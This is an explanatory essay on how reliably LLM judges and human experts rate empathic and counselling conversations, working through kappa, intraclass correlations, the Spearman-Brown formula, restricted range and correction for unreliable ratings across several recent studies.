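A median, like a majority vote, is easier to match than one rater, so the judge's 0.60 does not place it above the experts. A fourth expert whose scores correlated with the others' at 0.58 would correlate at about 0.68 with the average of the three. Kumar and colleagues therefore seem right to describe the judge as approaching expert reliability rather than matching it.

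The 0.60 may also be a favourable result for the judge. In a supplementary table that covers all three models with two kinds of prompt each, the six medians range from 0.40 to 0.57. Gemini's median there is 0.53 with the kind of prompt used in the main results. One caption in the supplement names an experimental release of Gemini, so a difference between versions may explain the gap.

### Which criteria experts agree on

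The medians conceal large differences between criteria:

| Criterion | Three expert pairs | Judge and median expert | Crowd and median expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.69, 0.77, 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.74, 0.76, 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.62, 0.69, 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Advice giving (Lend an Ear) | 0.54, 0.69, 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
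| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.37, 0.43, 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.26, 0.29, 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.35, 0.49, 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Fluency (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.11, 0.28, 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Each value comes from only 50 conversations. For a kappa of 0.60, a rough 95% interval is 0.39 to 0.75, so small differences between rows mean little.

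Experts agreed most on the criteria about asking questions and giving advice. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to visible markers in the text, since a rater can point to the question or the suggestion. They expect less agreement when a rater must guess what the supporter intended or how the other person felt. For "Interpretations", for instance, raters judge whether a reply communicates an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings.

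This explanation fits most of the criteria, but not all. One question in Perceived Empathy is about how much effort the supporter put into the reply. Nobody can see that in a transcript, yet the three pairs of experts had kappas of 0.64 to 0.78, possibly because they all used the reply's length as a sign of effort. The question about demonstrating understanding refers to paraphrasing, which is visible in a transcript, but the experts' kappas were below 0.50. Raters who find a paraphrase must still decide how much understanding it shows.

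For interpretations, the low agreement came mostly from Expert 1, whose kappas with the other two experts were 0.26 and 0.29. Experts 2 and 3 had a kappa of 0.62, so although the criterion may be ambiguous, they evidently read it in much the same way. This also helps explain how the judge could reach 0.59, because when two experts give the same score, that score is always the median.

The same expert affects the comparison between frameworks. The paper gives average expert kappas of 0.41 for Empathetic Dialogues, 0.46 for EPITOME, 0.55 for Lend an Ear and 0.60 for Perceived Empathy. These match the averages for Experts 1 and 2 alone. With all three pairs of experts, the averages are 0.44, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.61, so EPITOME is as reliable as Lend an Ear. The frameworks also differ in their conversations and scales, and no expert applied two frameworks to the same conversation, so the study can't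 show how much of the difference in agreement comes from the questions.

### Does the judge agree where the experts agree?

In Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026), Matthew Groh, who co-wrote the study, concludes that "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is." The main evidence is that, across the 21 criteria, the judge tended to agree more with experts where the experts agreed more with each other (correlation 0.67). For the crowd, the correlation was only 0.17.

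Twenty-one criteria are a small sample for this comparison. The approximate 95% intervals for the correlations run from 0.34 to 0.85 for the judge and from −0.28 to 0.56 for the crowd. They would be wider if they accounted for overlap between the criteria. The rounded values in the paper's table give a slightly lower correlation for the judge, about 0.6.

But the same pattern appears in *Rating the Raters* (2026), which compares nine language models with people on ten criteria for hateful online comments, not dialogues. People agreed most on whether a comment was respectful (alpha 0.81), and the models' average weighted kappa with the median person was also highest on that criterion, at 0.92. Across all ten criteria, human agreement and model–human agreement correlate at about 0.73.

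The most worrying exception in the empathy study is dismissing emotions. The experts agreed moderately well on it, but the judge's kappa was 0.17, and no model in the supplementary table exceeded 0.14 with either prompt. The models' alpha with each other was at least 0.51 on every criterion, so their ratings seem to reflect a shared standard for what counts as dismissive that differs from the experts' standard.

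In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowdworker agreed with them, but another thought the reply validated the person's emotions. The judge agreed with the experts on other aspects of this conversation, but its kappa of 0.17 for dismissiveness suggests that it would be poor at detecting chatbots that dismiss people's feelings, which a developer could not tell from the overall median of 0.60.

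### Overlapping criteria

Many of the 21 criteria measure nearly the same thing. Six questions in Perceived Empathy are about whether the reply would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for or seen. A rater who thinks a reply is warm will probably give it high scores on all six.

Kumar and colleagues measured this overlap with the variance inflation factor (VIF). For each criterion, they calculated how well the other criteria in the same framework predicted its scores. If R² is the share of the variation that the others predict, then:

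VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

A criterion has a VIF of 1 if the other criteria cannot predict it at all, and a VIF of 10 if they predict 90% of its variation. The VIF was above 10 for all three criteria in Empathetic Dialogues and for eight of the nine in Perceived Empathy.

Overlapping criteria give some aspects of quality more weight than others in any pooled figure. Suppose a framework has five nearly identical criteria for warmth, each with a kappa of 0.70, one for accuracy (0.20) and one for safety (0.30). The average of the seven kappas is 0.57. Counting warmth only once lowers the average to 0.40 with the same ratings.

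In the empathy study, removing the overlap would have little effect on the medians, because the six similar criteria have kappas near the middle of the range. The overlap matters more for the claim that the judge exceeded the experts' median of 0.58 on 15 of 21 criteria. Four of those 15 are feeling validated, affirmed, cared for and seen, so one success probably counts about four times. Reporting a kappa for each criterion and a measure of overlap lets readers see this.

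### Experts as a benchmark

Many studies treat the median expert score as the correct label and calculate a judge's F1 score against it. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's uses of a label that are correct, with recall, the share of items with that correct label that the judge labels correctly. Kumar and colleagues argue against this practice for subjective criteria. The experts themselves averaged an F1 of 64 on EPITOME's three-point scale but only 32 on Perceived Empathy's seven-point scale, because F1 counts a one-point miss as a complete error and a longer scale makes such misses more likely.

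Reducing a scale to two labels also makes the result depend on the cut-off. When the researchers compared one expert with the crowd on whether the person would feel accepted, F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on where they split the seven-point scale.

They recommend comparing the judge's agreement with the experts' agreement on the same criterion instead. But a judge can reach this benchmark simply because it is low. On fluency, the judge's kappa was 0.27 and the median for expert pairs was 0.28. The judge is about as good as the experts, but nobody should rely on either for this criterion. The kappas may be low because the experts found the criterion hard to apply, or because nearly all the replies were easy to read.

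Perceived Empathy also offers a rare chance to check whether the experts are right. Its raters predict how the person with the problem would feel, and the people with the problems had also rated the replies. On the six criteria those people rated, median kappa with their ratings was 0.11 for the experts and 0.33 for the crowd.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers agreed with recipients more than experts did because both groups score generously. Recipients mostly chose 5, 6 or 7, and crowdworkers also scored higher than experts. Weighted kappa is higher when two groups use the same part of the scale, so generous scoring could explain much of the crowd's advantage. Even so, a kappa of 0.11 is weak evidence that experts can predict how a particular person will feel. Their scores make more sense as judgements of whether a reply follows good practice, and an LLM judge that learns to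 match them learns that standard too.

### Do finer instructions help?

If experts disagree because a criterion is vague, more detailed instructions should help. The best evidence on this comes from texts other than dialogues. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians assess 300 written answers to patients' questions, with three physicians per answer. The physicians rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time.

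| Criterion | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentence ratings combined into one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

The coefficient is Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels. Rating individual sentences raised agreement on correctness but cut agreement on relevance by more than half. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can check one sentence against medical knowledge, whereas relevance depends on how the sentences work together. Agreement about risks remained low, perhaps because the physicians had to notice what an answer left out.

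The gain on correctness may be partly an artefact, because the physicians considered nearly every sentence correct and Randolph's kappa, like AC1, tends to be high when one label dominates. Rating by sentence also raised the correctness score of answers written by doctors from 0.78 to 0.99 out of 1, possibly because raters of whole answers had marked them down for being short. Rating by sentence took nearly twice as long, 460 seconds per answer instead of 239, although rating three sentences per answer gave similar results to rating six.

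The same detailed instructions did not consistently improve how well an LLM judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the physicians. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested other changes on student essays and on chatbot answers to written instructions. They changed only the judge's instructions and kept the existing human ratings, so their results show how to bring a judge's ratings closer to people's but not how to increase agreement among people.

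The study measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how often two raters put a pair of texts in the same order with how often they put them in opposite orders. Giving GPT-4o examples and background, and asking about each criterion separately, raised agreement on all the essay criteria. The smallest gain was from 0.696 to 0.698, and the largest was from 0.439 to 0.554. With a Llama model, the examples and background sometimes lowered agreement.

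Asking about one criterion at a time was especially useful for the chatbot answers. When GPT-4o answered all the yes-or-no questions about an answer together, it answered "yes" too often, and tau was 0.167. With separate questions, tau was 0.464. A single overall score did better than either, at 0.536, so splitting quality into smaller questions did not by itself bring the judge's ratings closer to people's. Huynh and colleagues note that dialogue quality remains untested.

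The empathy study's supplement includes a small test on conversations that compares a prompt with scored examples to one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning prompt raised the median kappa with the experts from 0.40 to 0.47 for GPT-4o and from 0.52 to 0.57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.48 for Gemini. On dismissing emotions, the judges' weakest criterion, it lowered agreement for all three models.

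## Counselling sessions that few experts rated in common

In the empathy study by Kumar and colleagues, all three experts rated all 200 conversations. Programmes that train doctors and teachers rarely have that much expert time. They usually divide the sessions among several experts and get a second rating for only a few. Researchers can then compare an LLM judge with only one expert's opinion of most sessions, and they have to use the few sessions rated twice to work out how far to trust that opinion.

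### One rating per session in three German corpora

*Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) used 195 practice conversations from one German university. In the TICKS corpus, medical students advised a simulated patient worried about a tick bite. In VACC, medical students talked to an actor playing a parent who hesitated to vaccinate a three-month-old baby. In TEACH, future teachers talked to a fellow student or an actor playing a parent.

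Experts rated the medical students using the Berlin Global Rating, a form with items on empathy, structure, and verbal and nonverbal expression. School counselling experts rated the future teachers using a questionnaire on techniques such as paraphrasing. Both forms end with an overall rating, which the judges had to predict.

| | TICKS | VACC | TEACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 57 | 53 | 85 |
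| Who gave the overall rating | One expert rated all | Four experts, 13–14 sessions each | Four experts, one per session |
| Shared sessions | A second expert rated 15% | Some double ratings, plus six calibration sessions | All four rated 24 sessions, on a different item |
| Reliability of one expert | 0.80 | 0.77–0.85 | 0.53 |
| Correlation with the expert: one judge's overall grade | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
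| Correlation with the expert: four judges, combined by a trained model | 0.485 | 0.486 | 0.597 |

The correlations are Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and equal 1 when the order is identical. In the second-to-last row, a small open model read the transcript and graded the session directly, as the judges in earlier sections did. In the last row, four such judges produced 26 scores per session, on criteria such as active listening and coherence. A regression model trained on two of the corpora then used those scores to predict the overall ratings in the third.

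The single judge agreed with the experts about as well as the non-experts in the sessions did. The simulated patients' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.33 in TICKS and 0.47 in VACC, and the students' self-ratings did so at 0.31 and 0.29.

The choice of criteria mattered more than their wording. With one model, replacing general qualities such as clarity and engagement with criteria from the experts' forms raised the average correlation from 0.32 to 0.41. Adding the forms' descriptions of each score level raised it only to 0.42. In VACC, a microphone failure had assigned 16% of the speech segments to the wrong speaker, and correcting these labels also raised the correlation there, from 0.40 to 0.49.

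The combined system, which also used some nonverbal measurements, was better at ranking sessions than at marking them. Its average prediction was 3.28 for sessions that experts rated 2 and 3.94 for sessions they rated 5. Hallmen and André therefore suggest using it to decide which sessions to look at first rather than to report marks.

### Where the variation in ratings comes from

The reliability figures in the table are intraclass correlations (ICCs). An ICC divides the variation in a set of scores into three parts: real differences between items, differences in how high or low each rater scores in general, and whatever is left over, such as a rater's momentary lapse or particular dislike of one conversation. In this invented example, three raters score four conversations:

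| Conversation | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |

The calculation starts with three "mean squares". The mean square for items is the variance of the conversation averages times the number of raters, or 0.67 × 3 = 2. The mean square for raters is the variance of the rater averages times the number of conversations, or 0.25 × 4 = 1. The remainder for each score is the score minus its conversation average and its rater average, plus the overall average of 3. The squared remainders add up to 4, and dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 gives a mean square of 0.67.

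Left-over variation also makes the averages differ a little, so the formulas subtract it:

variance between items = (2 − 0.67) / 3 = 0.44

variance between raters = (1 − 0.67) / 4 = 0.08

left-over variance = 0.67

An ICC is the share of the variance that comes from the items. There are two versions for a single rater:

consistency = items / (items + left over) = 0.44 / 1.11 = 0.40

absolute agreement = items / (items + raters + left over) = 0.44 / 1.19 = 0.37

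Consistency and absolute agreement are close because the raters' averages are close. If Rater 3 had scored every conversation one point higher, the variance between raters would have risen to 0.92 and absolute agreement would have fallen to 0.22. Consistency would have stayed at 0.40.

Papers use several notations for the ICC. A 1 at the end, as in ICC(2,1), means the reliability of a single rater, and a k means the reliability of the average of k raters. ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement and treats the raters as a sample from a larger pool. ICC(3,1) normally measures consistency among the particular raters in the study. Some papers instead use ICC(A,1) for absolute agreement and ICC(C,1) for consistency.

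### A judge that ranks well and scores too high

Consistency and absolute agreement differ widely in MentalAlign-70k, a collection of ratings from *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026). The ratings cover 1,000 one-turn conversations, each made up of a message from someone seeking help, one human reply and replies from nine language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including empathy and safety.

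On empathy, GPT-4o and the experts had a consistency ICC of 0.835 but an absolute-agreement ICC of only 0.288. The experts' average score was 3.96 and GPT-4o's was 4.78. The published figures imply these variances:

| Source of variance | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Between the sources of the replies | 0.145 |
| Between GPT-4o and the experts | 0.331 |
| Left over | 0.029 |

Consistency is 0.145 / 0.174, or 0.83, because it excludes the middle row. Absolute agreement includes that row and falls to 0.145 / 0.505, or 0.29, because GPT-4o's higher scoring adds more than twice as much variance as the real differences between the replies.

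A developer can use GPT-4o's ranking to find the most empathic of several chatbots. Its scores would not work for withdrawing every chatbot whose average empathy falls below 4, because GPT-4o would rate few of them, if any, that low.

Badawi and colleagues argue that a constant offset is easy to correct. If a judge scores every reply exactly 0.8 too high, its consistency is perfect and subtracting 0.8 fixes the scores. Real offsets are less uniform. GPT-4o cannot score a reply 0.8 too high if the experts already gave it 4.5, so its scores bunch together near the top of the scale. The consistency ICC partly reflects this bunching, although Badawi and colleagues describe it as a measure of ranking alone. A judge that ranked replies perfectly but spread its scores half as widely as the experts would have a correlation of 1 and a consistency ICC of 0.80.

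The researchers also calculated these ICCs after averaging each source's scores over the 1,000 conversations, which removes most of the random error in single replies. Their mean squared error for GPT-4o on empathy, apparently calculated on single replies, is 1.39. The offset accounts for 0.82², or 0.67, of this error. The remaining 0.72 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.85 points, so GPT-4o would often misjudge an individual reply even after correcting for the offset.

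The human replies also raised the consistency figure considerably. Each comparison covered nine sources, which the published averages show were eight models and the human reply. The experts gave the human replies about 2.8 for empathy, well below every model. Without them, the variance of the experts' averages would fall from 0.25 to 0.07. This dependence on one source probably explains why the 95% interval for GPT-4o's consistency is so wide, from 0.33 to 0.89.

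### One expert or the average of a panel

Averaging several raters cancels part of their random error. If r is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

panel reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

It follows from the definition of the ICC. Averaging k raters leaves the variance between items unchanged and divides the other variances by k.

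In TEACH, r is 0.53 for one expert. The average of four experts therefore has a reliability of 4 × 0.53 / (1 + 3 × 0.53) = 2.12 / 2.59, or 0.82, the figure Hallmen and André report for the whole panel. With three experts, the reliability would be 1.59 / 2.06, or 0.77, and reaching 0.90 would take eight experts.

The TEACH judges had to predict one expert's rating, so the relevant figure is 0.53. The 0.82 would apply only if four experts had rated every session and the researchers had averaged those ratings.

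A paper that gives only the panel figure can make raters seem to agree more than they do. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, had three graduate-level researchers rate 70 simulated dialogues about emotionally and ethically difficult situations. They report ICC(3,k) values from 0.675 to 0.720 and describe the agreement as "moderate to strong". The formula can be turned around to find the reliability of one rater:

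single-rater reliability = panel reliability / (k − (k − 1) × panel reliability)

| Criterion | Average of three raters, reported | One rater, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful tone | 0.675 | 0.41 |
| Ethical guidance | 0.688 | 0.42 |
| Empathy | 0.720 | 0.46 |
| Specificity and engagement | 0.716 | 0.46 |

On the scale that Badawi and colleagues use, an ICC from 0.50 to 0.75 is "moderate" and anything lower is "poor". Reliability is therefore moderate for the panel's ratings taken together but poor for a single researcher's ratings. Both figures measure consistency, so they would not change if one researcher had scored every dialogue two points lower.

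Deng and colleagues had a good reason to calculate the panel figure, because they compared their LLM judge with the average of the three raters. But the figure measures the reliability of that average, not how closely two people agreed, so a team with only one rater could not expect a reliability of 0.7.

The gap grows with the size of the panel. For *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2026), Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues collected ratings from 15 counselling experts on 18 Japanese sessions in which one language model counselled another about a problem at work. The criteria come from motivational interviewing, a method of helping people find their own reasons to change. "Change talk" is what a client says in favour of changing, and "sustain talk" is what they say against it.

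| Criterion | One expert, reported | Average of 15, reported | Average of 9, calculated | Average of 3, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Softening sustain talk | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Partnership | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Overall quality | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Each session had ratings from only 8 to 10 of the 15 experts, so the reported averages describe a full panel that never rated any one session, as Kiuchi and colleagues warn. The column for nine experts is closer to the reference they used. With three of these experts per session, the reference would have been rather poor on every criterion.

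The experts might have agreed more after training together. Kiuchi and colleagues held no joint practice session because they wanted the opinions of working professionals and thought that few studies had the resources to train a dedicated team. Joint training can raise the reliability of a single rater, but the Spearman-Brown formula estimates only the effect of adding more raters of the same kind. It also treats disagreement as random. If experts hold different standards, their average rating can look reliable even though it reflects no expert's standard.

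Repeated runs of an LLM judge can produce an even more misleading ICC. Kiuchi and colleagues ran four judges three times on every session. On partnership, Gemini 3.5 Flash had an ICC of 0.95 between runs, far above the 0.26 between experts. As in VERA-MH, this consistency did not prevent errors. The experts' average partnership score was 2.09 for a chatbot with a minimal prompt and 3.20 for the same chatbot with a structured prompt. Gemini gave 1.50 and 4.42, too low for the first and too high for the second, so subtracting a constant would not correct both.

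On overall quality, all four judges scored well above the experts' average, by 1.17 points (Claude Opus 4.8) to 1.93 points (Gemini).

### When the items are too similar

In VACC, the four experts shared six calibration sessions. All four rated five of them and two rated the sixth, giving 31 pairs of ratings. The ratings were identical in 42% of the pairs and within one point of each other in 94%. But Krippendorff's alpha, calculated for ordered scores, was only 0.24.

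An alpha of 0.24 means that the experts disagreed 76% as much as they would if someone had shuffled all the ratings among the sessions. If the six students performed about equally well, which statisticians call restricted range, shuffling changes little, and alpha will be low however careful the experts were.

The ICC also falls when sessions differ less from one another, even if raters' errors stay the same. Suppose those errors have a variance of 0.4. If the variance between sessions is 1.2, the ICC for absolute agreement is 1.2 / 1.6, or 0.75. If the variance between sessions is 0.13, the ICC is 0.13 / 0.53, or about 0.25.

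TEACH supports this explanation. On its 24 shared sessions, experts gave identical ratings in 47% of pairs and ratings within one point in 97%. These rates are hardly better than in VACC, but alpha was 0.52. The comparison is inexact because the TEACH experts used a four-point scale for these ratings, which makes close agreement easier.

Hallmen and André also attribute the low alpha to restricted range, and rely instead on an earlier study's ICCs of 0.77 to 0.85 for double-rated VACC sessions. That is reasonable, although the experts had worked together for a long time and reached some ratings by consensus, which may have raised those ICCs. With only six sessions, an alpha of 0.24 is compatible with anything from no reliability to good reliability.

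The 94% is not strong evidence either, because even random ratings will mostly be within one point of each other if nearly all are 3s and 4s. To judge agreement, a reader needs to know how close the ratings are, how spread out the scores are, and the reliability coefficient.

Restricted range may also explain two results from the other studies. The Japanese experts' reliability of 0.03 for softening sustain talk is the lowest in their study. They described the simulated clients as compliant, with little resistance, so the counsellors had few chances to show the skill. In MentalAlign-70k, the experts' average safety scores for the nine models were all between 4.46 and 4.96, which left little difference for the judges to detect. The judges' consistency with the experts on safety was between 0.26 and 0.69. On guidance, where the averages ranged from 3.07 to 4.51, it was at least 0.85 for every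 judge. Badawi and colleagues suggest that language models may lack the necessary expertise on safety, but a fair test would need more unsafe replies, as with the rare labels in VERA-MH.

### Correcting a correlation for unreliable ratings

Random error in the ratings also lowers a judge's correlation with them. It makes the ratings vary more without making them follow the judge's scores any better. If errors are independent, then:

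observed correlation = correlation without error × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

A judge whose scores exactly matched the quality of each TEACH session would therefore correlate at 0.73 (√0.53) with a single expert and at 0.91 (√0.82) with the average of four. Hallmen and André so compare their results with 0.73 rather than 1. They call this figure a rough reference, not a strict ceiling, partly because the formula is for ordinary correlations and they use rank correlations.

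Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate what the correlation would be without error. In TEACH, four experts rated how helpful each of the 24 shared conversations was. The average of their ratings correlated at 0.57 with the overall rating from the main study, which came from one expert. The reliabilities are 0.82 for the average and 0.53 for the single rating:

0.57 / √(0.82 × 0.53) = 0.57 / 0.66 = 0.86

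Hallmen and André conclude that the two items measure the same quality. They may be right, but the estimate of 0.86 is very uncertain. With 24 sessions, a 95% interval for the correlation of 0.57 runs from roughly 0.22 to 0.79. Dividing both ends by 0.66 gives an interval of 0.33 to 1.20 for the 0.86, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1.

The correction also assumes that errors in the two scores are unrelated. In TEACH, the expert who gave the overall rating was also one of the four on the panel. An expert who took an unfair dislike to a student may have marked that student down on both items, which would raise the correlation. If each expert's errors were the same on both items, and the items measured the same thing, the observed correlation would be about 0.80 and the corrected one 1.22. The errors probably overlap less than that, but 0.86 is still likely to be too high.

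A reliability estimate that is too low also causes overcorrection. In VACC, the four judges' combined predictions correlated with the experts at 0.486. The corrected figure is 0.54 if the experts' reliability is 0.80, but it would be 0.99 with the alpha of 0.24 from the six similar sessions, which would make the judges appear almost perfect. The reliability estimate must come from items with about the same spread as those used to measure the correlation.

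TEACH does not fully meet this condition. Its 0.53 comes from the helpfulness item, and no one has measured the reliability of the overall rating that the judges predicted. The experts also switched that rating from a five-point to a four-point scale after the first 24 sessions. For an earlier version of the system, the correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 depending on how the researchers converted one scale to the other. The judges' corrected correlation of 0.82 (0.597 divided by 0.73) is therefore weak evidence that they did better on TEACH than on the medical corpora.

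Deng and colleagues found that their judge correlated with the average human rating at 0.652 on empathy but only 0.339 on ethical guidance, and they suggest this is because humans agree less on fine-grained ethical judgements. However, the gap remains after a rough correction for the unreliability of the human ratings, which gives 0.77 and 0.41. The raters were also slightly less reliable on respectful tone than on ethical guidance, yet the judge's correlation was higher on respectful tone, at 0.537. So the judge was probably worse at assessing ethical guidance.

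These examples correct only for error in the human ratings, which makes sense when measuring how well a judge performs, because a judge's own inconsistency is part of its performance. The correction also depends on treating disagreement between experts as error. Hallmen and André acknowledge the objection that competent experts may value different things, in which case there is no error-free rating for a judge to match.

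### How many sessions to share

The number of shared sessions determines how precisely a study can estimate reliability. For n sessions with k raters each, a standard approximation is:

standard error of r ≈ √[2 × (1 − r)² × (1 + (k − 1) × r)² / (k × (k − 1) × (n − 1))]

For the 24 shared sessions in TEACH, with r = 0.53 and k = 4, the standard error is 0.10. The 95% interval is about 0.33 to 0.73, so the reliability of the four-expert average could be from 0.66 to 0.92. In TICKS, the 15% of sessions that were double-rated come to about nine, and a reliability of 0.80 based on nine sessions has an interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.95.

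For a true reliability of 0.53, the formula gives these approximate numbers of shared sessions:

| Raters per shared session | Margin of ±0.20 | Margin of ±0.15 | Margin of ±0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 90 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 55 | 120 |
| 4 | 25 | 45 | 95 |

In a sparse design, every session needs one rating anyway, so only the ratings beyond the first are extra work. For a margin of ±0.20, two raters per shared session require about 50 additional ratings, three require 60 and four require 75. Collecting a second rating on many sessions therefore takes fewer ratings than collecting a third and fourth on a few. This advantage disappears when raters agree very little. At a reliability of 0.25, all three designs require about 85 additional ratings.

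The shared sessions should also connect all the raters. If Experts 1 and 2 share sessions only with each other, and Experts 3 and 4 do the same, no one can tell whether the first two are stricter or had weaker students. Four experts form six pairs. If each pair shares eight sessions, 48 of the 85 TEACH sessions have two ratings, and each expert rates 12 more sessions than without sharing. This design would estimate reliability about as precisely as having all four experts rate the same 24 sessions, with 48 additional ratings instead of 72.

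Such a rotation also lets researchers estimate how strict each expert is. Suppose the leftover error in a single rating has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If all four experts rate only five sessions in common, as in VACC, the estimated difference in strictness between two experts has a standard error of 0.44 points. With the rotation, the standard error is 0.25 points, because Experts 1 and 2 can also be compared through the sessions that each shares with Experts 3 and 4. In VACC, an expert who is half a point stricter than the others lowers the ratings of a quarter of the students, and researchers could easily miss this in the calibration sessions.

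Four experts give only a rough idea of how much experts in general differ in strictness, even if they rate more sessions in common. To generalize about absolute agreement, a study therefore needs more raters as well as more sessions.

Researchers should choose the shared sessions at random from the whole study and collect the extra ratings on the same item and scale as the first. Choosing only typical sessions lowers the ICC by restricting the range of scores, while choosing only the best and worst inflates it. The 24 shared sessions in TEACH were the first 24, from before the experts changed their scale, so they provide little information about how reliable the other 61 ratings were.

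## Three psychiatrists who did not agree

When researchers average several experts' scores, they usually treat disagreement as random error that will cancel out. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues tested this assumption by having three psychiatrists score 360 chatbot replies to people with mental-health problems. The psychiatrists agreed poorly, and much of their disagreement came from stable differences of opinion, such as whether a chatbot must remind the user that it is an AI.

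The study covers single replies, each to one invented message, rather than whole conversations. It did not test an LLM judge, but it concerns the kind of human scores that developers use to train and check such judges.

### Eight criteria, three sets of scores

The researchers wrote messages that either openly stated or only hinted at problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and heavy drinking. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages.

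The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together, going through the scales, scoring practice replies and discussing their differences. Each then scored all 360 replies alone, without knowing which model had written each one. They scored every reply on eight criteria from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with a written description of each score.

| Criterion | ICC, one rater | Krippendorff's alpha | Average, A | Average, B | Average, C |
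|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
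| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The ICC here measures absolute agreement, and Jafari and colleagues call anything below 0.40 poor. Restricted range may partly explain the low ICCs. Most of the averages are between 3.5 and 4.8, so there may have been too few bad replies to distinguish from good ones. But this cannot explain why C's average for boundaries is 1.69 points below A's.

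C gave the lowest scores of the three psychiatrists for empathy and boundaries but was the most lenient on harm. Jafari and colleagues write that C saw the most potential for harm, because C gave the highest scores on the two harm criteria. In their rubric, however, a 5 on these criteria means no foreseeable harm, so C's high scores mean that C saw the least potential for harm.

Disagreement was greater on some of the most dangerous subjects. The researchers measured it by the mean absolute deviation of a reply's three scores, which is 0.67 for scores of 4, 3 and 2. It averaged 0.598 for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap of 0.14 points has a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.26, so it is probably real but may be very small. The abstract ranks suicide and self-harm first for disagreement, but the average was marginally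 higher for replies about hallucinations, at 0.602.

### Would more psychiatrists help?

With all eight criteria pooled, the ICC is 0.269 for a single psychiatrist's ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula gives 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269), or 0.525, for the average of three, which matches the published figure. Reaching 0.75 would require averaging the ratings of nine psychiatrists.

Even an estimate of nine psychiatrists is optimistic, because pooling criteria with different average scores raises the coefficient, as it did in VERA-MH. When the eight criteria are analyzed separately, their ICCs average 0.21, which would require 12 psychiatrists. The boundaries criterion alone would require 32.

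These calculations assume that psychiatrists differ at random around a common standard. Suppose instead that half of all psychiatrists require a chatbot to say it is an AI, and the other half require only that it refer the user to a professional. A reply that gives a referral but doesn't say it comes from an AI gets a 2 from the first half and a 4 from the second. With nine psychiatrists the average will be near 3, and with 90 it will be very close to 3.

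The average does become more repeatable, as the formula predicts, but it settles on a score that no psychiatrist would give. That score also depends on who is recruited, and would be 2.67 if two thirds of the panel came from the first group. A hospital whose psychiatrists all trained together might recruit nine from the same group, find almost perfect agreement, and get a different score from another hospital.

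The researchers chose the three psychiatrists for their different specialities, theoretical orientations and patients, so the three may have disagreed more than psychiatrists picked at random would have.

### What a negative alpha means

On boundaries, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies (92%), while A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. Alpha was −0.203, with a 95% interval of −0.244 to −0.160. Jafari and colleagues conclude that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low. That could mean that C gave lower scores throughout or that C disliked the replies A liked best, and the negative alpha is consistent with both.

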